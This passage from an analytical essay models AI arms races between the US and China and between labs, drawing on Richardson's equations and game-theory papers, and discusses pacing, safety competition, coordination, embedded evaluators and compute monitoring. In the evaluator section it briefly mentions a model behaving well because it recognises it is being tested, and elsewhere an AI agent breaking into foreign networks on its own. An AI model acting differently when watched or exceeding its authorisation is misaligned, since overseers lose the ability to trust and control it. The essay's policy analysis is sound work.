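*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024), from the Dutch research institute TNO, simulates two countries acquiring autonomous weapons such as drones. The model starts from Forrester's version of Richardson's equations and includes attempts to hold a rival back. The hegemon begins with the larger economy and better weapons. The rising nation's economy grows faster, and the country uses fewer people to operate its weapons because it requires less human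 control over them. Each country decides how much to build using an estimate of the other's arsenal that can be about 25 percent too high or too low.

The researchers ran the model 5,000 times with different assumptions. They counted an arms race whenever a country's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent in five years, and they defined the winner as the country with the more effective fleet after 30 years.

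| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the hegemon won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Both countries cap autonomy | 29% | 12% |
| Hegemon hinders the rising nation | 10% | 87% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | No races |

Without a race, the hegemon came out ahead in half the runs, so it had good reason to avoid racing. Races were more common when the countries were quick to change how large a lead they wanted. Capping autonomy made races less common but hurt the hegemon, because the countries then competed on numbers, where the rising nation had the advantage.

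The model makes hindering the rival look very effective, but it leaves out the chance of failure, the cost, and the damage to trade and reputation. It therefore cannot show whether export controls provoke a backlash that would undo them. It also assumes that AI improves at the same pace whether or not the countries race, so its results apply to the build-up of weapons that use AI, not to the development of AI itself.

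### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that it can. Pacing here means running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while continuing to put AI to use. Parrack argues that America's main advantage over China is its compute, since its research lead is only a few months and China could erase much of it by stealing or distilling American models. Slowing down would give labs time to improve their security. It might add little delay overall, because safety failures had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

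More compute also speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match its rival's speed with less than a third of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

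Even if China caught up in model quality, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China used half of its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, China would have 0.5 units left for other uses and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American labs each matched China's research compute, the United States would still have 15 times as much left.

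Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its compute when American companies could not, export controls might fail during the slowdown, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports the first, arguing that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab, and that China has enough to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and perhaps several times more. But Parrack estimates that each leading American lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. Losing the lead by accident would do less harm if the United States could still deploy far more AI, unless a slightly better model could defeat many slightly worse ones.

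The failure of export controls is harder to answer, because the whole argument depends on the US advantage in compute. That dependence also makes the plan difficult to offer to Beijing. The United States can slow down without falling behind because China has far fewer chips, and *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

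### The case for racing

If China would develop AI at the same pace whatever the United States did, and a Chinese lead would be dangerous, then the United States is not making a mistake by responding to China's progress. In Richardson's terms, China's reaction coefficient would be zero, so there would be no escalation loop. The United States could build as fast as it liked without provoking China, and holding back would only shrink its lead.

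Amodei believes a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, because an authoritarian government would control the technology. He also thinks a large American lead could make a race safer. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said his worry about racing and his support for export controls "aren't really opposed", and that he was concerned about the two countries being equally matched. Anthropic has since argued that working with China on safety is most likely to succeed if America keeps its compute advantage. The company benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but that does not make the argument wrong.

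A lead is only useful if it lasts or the leader does something with it. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, asks what America would do if it reached human-level AI a year before China. In this scenario, America's success convinces China that human-level AI is possible, and China starts a crash programme. The essay considers American sabotage and air strikes unlikely, and argues that a year of economic growth would not stop China from catching up. On this view China's reaction coefficient is not zero, and a zero in today's data could mean that China has not reacted yet.

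### When racing is in a country's interest

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that two countries can both build AI as fast as possible even though going fast is bad for each of them. Grace compares them to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A country therefore can't conclude that racing is in its interest just because its rival is racing.

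Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when speed would be in a state's interest. In their model two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of being first but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for both if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the authors plot, their formulas reduce to two conditions:

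a state keeps to a mutual pause if C ≥ 5.18Wq − 1

a state pauses even if its rival races if C ≥ 19.73Wq − 1

The table applies them to a race in which losing is worth nothing (W = 1), first between equals and then with a leader who has an 88 percent chance of winning.

| Stable outcome | Equal states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, the other races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
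| Either both race or both pause | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

When two states are equally matched, there is a wide range in which both would prefer a joint pause but neither would pause alone, so the outcome depends on trust. A clear leader has less to gain from taking risks and may pause by itself, while the state behind keeps racing because caution would leave it little chance of winning. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the cutoffs for equal states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also makes pausing easier.

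In this model, a state that pauses can still be first to build superintelligence, and if it is, there is no risk of catastrophe. This generously assumes that the time gained by pausing solves the safety problem completely. The model also lets each state choose only once, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would involve a series of moves.

Governments act on the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control of AI has been rising since 2023. Trump, however, responded to the call for a slowdown by saying people were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he believes that, he has little reason to pause, however large the actual danger is.

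### How the national race affects the labs

Rivalry with China also makes competition between American labs harder to restrain. A law requiring all of them to test their models for longer would restrain every lab at once, as a higher fatigue coefficient would. But all of them might lose ground to China, and Johnson cited that risk as a reason to reject a moratorium and let the companies regulate themselves. Amodei told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too.

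The labs' competition in turn speeds up the national race. When OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other, American models improve faster, even if Washington hasn't decided to respond to China. Chinese developers then have better models to learn from, and their progress gives American politicians a new reason not to slow the labs. But if Parrack is right about compute, this reason is weaker than Trump and Johnson suggest, because the United States could cap its labs' research without losing the lead to China.

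## Ways to break the loop

Proposals for ending AI races act on different parts of the loop. One party can stop building, the parties can compete on something other than capability, they can agree to react less to each other, or they can make each other's progress easier to check.

### One side slows down alone

The Systems Thinker argues that an arms race takes two parties but that either of them can stop it. If one side stops building, the other feels less threatened and has less reason to build. The spiral can then run in reverse, as it did when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut his country's arms.

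Richardson's equations partly agree. If A freezes its level at x, B's level settles at

y = (lx + h)/b

because B's own fatigue eventually cancels its reaction to a fixed target. This works even in the runaway example (k = l = 1.2). If A freezes at 10, B climbs to 13 and stops, so A ends the race at the price of a limited lead for B. The price rises if A waits: if it freezes at 100, B settles at 121. Getting B to come down takes more than a freeze. With both at 10, A would have to cut its level below 7.5 before B's began to fall. An AI lab would find that hard, since it can withdraw a model but cannot unlearn how to build it.

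The limit on B's lead depends on fatigue, which recursive self-improvement could cancel. Suppose B's AI systems speed up its research in proportion to B's own level, at a rate s. B's fatigue coefficient then shrinks from 1 to 1 − s. If A stays frozen at 10, B's level settles at 13/(1 − s), which is 26 if s is 0.5 and 130 if s is 0.9. With A still frozen, B adds 13 a year forever if s is 1 and grows exponentially if s is higher. If both sides improve themselves this way, even the stable example (k = l = 0.5) becomes a runaway race once s passes 0.5.

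In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, s is rising, and a one-sided freeze that would work today could fail later.

The Systems Thinker offers less hope for companies than for countries. A firm in a price war seldom stops alone, because customers usually go to whoever is cheaper. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm earns less by slowing down alone than by racing. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the range where either racing or pacing can last. One firm is exactly at the safety threshold, and a rival slightly behind it always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety progress until the rival draws level, and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The slowdown removes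 the risk for a short period, but the leader loses its whole lead.

But the loss is only 1.5 percent, and if the rival stopped racing once they were level, the leader's payoff would rise to about 0.370, according to the paper's formulas. A leader unsure of its rival should therefore try slowing down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that the rival will reciprocate. This assumes the leader starts with no risk. If capabilities are already far beyond the safety threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

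### A race to the top

Anthropic's strategy is to change the relative measure, so that labs compete on safety as well as capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes several ways one company's good practices could spread. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public oversee the whole industry. Its practices can also attract staff whom rivals want. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, Amodei reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

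Competing on safety would add a second, benign escalation loop without stopping the first. Amodei says a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that its rivals follow it in both races. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so copying them would not make up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that a company can exert some of this influence without being in front, which weakens the case for staying there. Mowshowitz adds that recruits may not be reliable witnesses, because someone who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices were why they joined.

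Rivals have copied some of these practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. But governments were also pressing labs for such policies. Britain asked leading labs to publish theirs before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Other developers have also adopted parts of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles.

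These practices were fairly easy to copy. Publishing a policy takes a lab little effort, and a better training method may improve its product. A promise to pause is much harder to keep, and Anthropic itself dropped its own, citing competition. The race to the top seems weakest where a safety practice would make a lab fall behind in the race to build more capable AI.

### Agreeing to react less

Coordination is meant to let the parties slow down without any one of them falling behind. In the runaway example, the race becomes stable if both parties cut their reaction coefficients from 1.2 to below 1, a reduction of about a sixth. If A acts alone, it has to cut its coefficient by almost a third, to below 0.83, and it falls behind. At 0.8, for instance, A settles at 45 and B at 55. A weak agreement may still allow a large build-up, since two parties with coefficients of 0.9 each settle at 10,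 but two with coefficients of 0.99 each settle at 100.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

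John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need to coordinate. Common knowledge could matter in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will pace only if it expects the other to. A public statement can change that expectation without changing anyone's profits, but employees who sign it cannot commit their employers.

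Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to do this whatever its rivals did. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November Amodei turned part of this plan into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit might require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In the equations above, this limit would hold down s, which an agreement about reactions alone cannot do.

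Labs may not be legally free to make the second step's agreement themselves. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. The likely obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or restrict output. An agreement to delay better models could look like a restriction on output. In a partly similar case in 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. AI labs would have a better defense, since they would be delaying a product to make it safer, but a court might not accept it. Legislation avoids the problem because each lab can obey the law without making an agreement with its rivals.

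The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei writes that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. Audits and controls might add a little fatigue, but a company that presses ahead still reacts to its rivals as much as before. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did.

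By the end of the September summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China had only promised to talk about AI. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed to hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence" and set the exchange for "by November". Neither passage defines an incident or requires a country to report one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

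The channel could still be useful if an AI agent broke into another country's networks on its own, because a quick explanation might stop that country from treating the accident as an attack. This would prevent a sudden jump in fear but leave both reaction coefficients unchanged. Similarly, when the Soviet side shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy broke the immediate escalation by refusing to retaliate. But as The Systems Thinker points out, the two countries still distrusted each other, and their arms race went on.

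### What evaluators and chip counts can check

A party that agrees to slow down needs to know whether the others are slowing down too. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A team from an outside organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models, would check that a lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

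Evaluators inside a lab can learn about a model months before its release and notice if the lab skips a test it promised to run. But they would struggle to rule out a project nobody told them about, and they may misjudge a model that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. They also need the lab's permission, or a law, to be there, which makes them a more plausible check on American labs than on Chinese ones.

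Compute monitoring needs less access. Large training runs take many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and measure how heavily a lab uses them. This could help enforce a limit on the size of a training run. It is less useful for enforcing a limit on research, such as the one Parrack proposes for American labs, because inspectors would have to tell research from other uses. For example, in reinforcement learning a model makes huge numbers of attempts at tasks, which from outside can look much like a model serving customers.

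A fixed limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, then after two years a lab could stay within the limit and train a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. Chip counts would miss smuggled chips, and distillation lets a lab gain capability with little training of its own. Chip counts and evaluators work best together, with the counts used to look for hidden sites and the evaluators examining the work at known ones.

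### How soon cheating has to show

Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to labs whose progress stays hidden until they release it. Each lab paces until it sees the other stop pacing, then races from then on. The same readiness to react that drives an arms race in Richardson's equations sustains pacing here. But a lab that cheats can race until its rival responds. If the response takes time L, the cheater builds a lead of L(1 − v), where v is the speed of safety progress, and keeps it because both labs then race at full speed.

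Pacing cannot last if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, even when cheating becomes visible quickly. Above the upper cutoff, it can last however long progress stays hidden. Between the cutoffs, whether pacing can last depends on that delay. The table applies the paper's formula to firms whose own progress at full speed would double their profits every year. It sets v at 1/2 and assumes that a rival's progress hurts a firm half as much as its own progress helps, and that the risk is constant whenever the leading model is above the safety threshold.

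| Annual chance of disaster above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 16% | None |
| 19% | 3 months |
| 23% | 9 months |
| 27% | 21 months |
| Above 29% | Any |

These firms are very impatient and value a profit about two thirds less if it comes a year later. More patient firms could tolerate longer delays, but at the lower risks in this range, a few months of secrecy could still determine whether pacing survives. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that labs can benefit from letting evaluators reveal internal progress before release. This shortens the delay only if rivals hear about the progress, so an evaluator who must keep everything confidential would not help. Openness also doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms racing is still an equilibrium however short the delay and however high the risk.

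### When knowing more about a rival is dangerous

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about capabilities can run a more dangerous race. Take two teams with maximum enmity, in a race where skill matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 5). If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is 5 percent, and if each also knows its rival's, the risk is 19 percent. A team that knows it is ahead by 0.3 can go no higher than a safety level of 0.3 without letting a rival that takes no precautions overtake it. At that level, its chance of causing a disaster is 70 percent. At µ = 1, where skill matters less, the risk is 67 percent whether each team knows only its own capability or its rival's as well.

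The two models differ on what a team can do with information about its rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its precautions once and the winner takes the prize, so a team that knows a rival's capability can work out how many corners it must cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, with no final prize, so a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond and make cheating unprofitable. Openness is therefore safer if labs expect to compete for years than if they expect one breakthrough to settle everything, since there may then be no later chance to punish a cheat.

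Labs might get the benefit of openness with less of the danger, because the two come from knowing different things. To keep pacing going, a lab needs to know whether its rival has broken the agreed limit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the harm comes from knowing how far ahead or behind the rival is. An evaluator could certify that a lab was within the limit without publishing the scores of the lab's AI models, although rivals would still learn a good deal from whatever the lab released.

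Richardson's equations have no cheating to deter, so information affects them differently. Suppose each side sees the other's level τ years late. The condition for λ becomes

(λ + a)(λ + b) = kl e^(−2λτ)

If ab is greater than kl, no disturbance can persist or grow, because one that did would make the left side at least ab in size and the right side at most kl. A delay in learning about a rival therefore never turns a stable race into a runaway one. In the runaway example, the delay slows the race because each rival chases an older, lower target. A one-year delay cuts the long-run growth rate from 20 percent a year to about 9 percent.

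A delay in a party's own fatigue is more dangerous. In the stable example (k = l = 0.5), if each side feels the burden of its own level more than about 1.2 years late, both levels rise and fall by ever larger amounts. A lab risks something similar if it discovers safety problems long after building the models that cause them.

Overestimating a rival can also destabilise a race, depending on the kind of error. If each side in the stable example always overestimates the other by one unit, the error acts like extra grievance, and both settle at 3 instead of 2. A percentage error multiplies the reaction coefficients, which is why a 10 percent overestimate was enough to start a race in Kreutzer's simulation, where both countries wanted parity. At k = l = 0.5, both sides would have to overestimate by more than 100 percent before the race escalated without limit. In these equations, verification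 therefore slows a race if it corrects overestimates, but speeds it up if it reveals that a rival is further ahead than the other side had thought.
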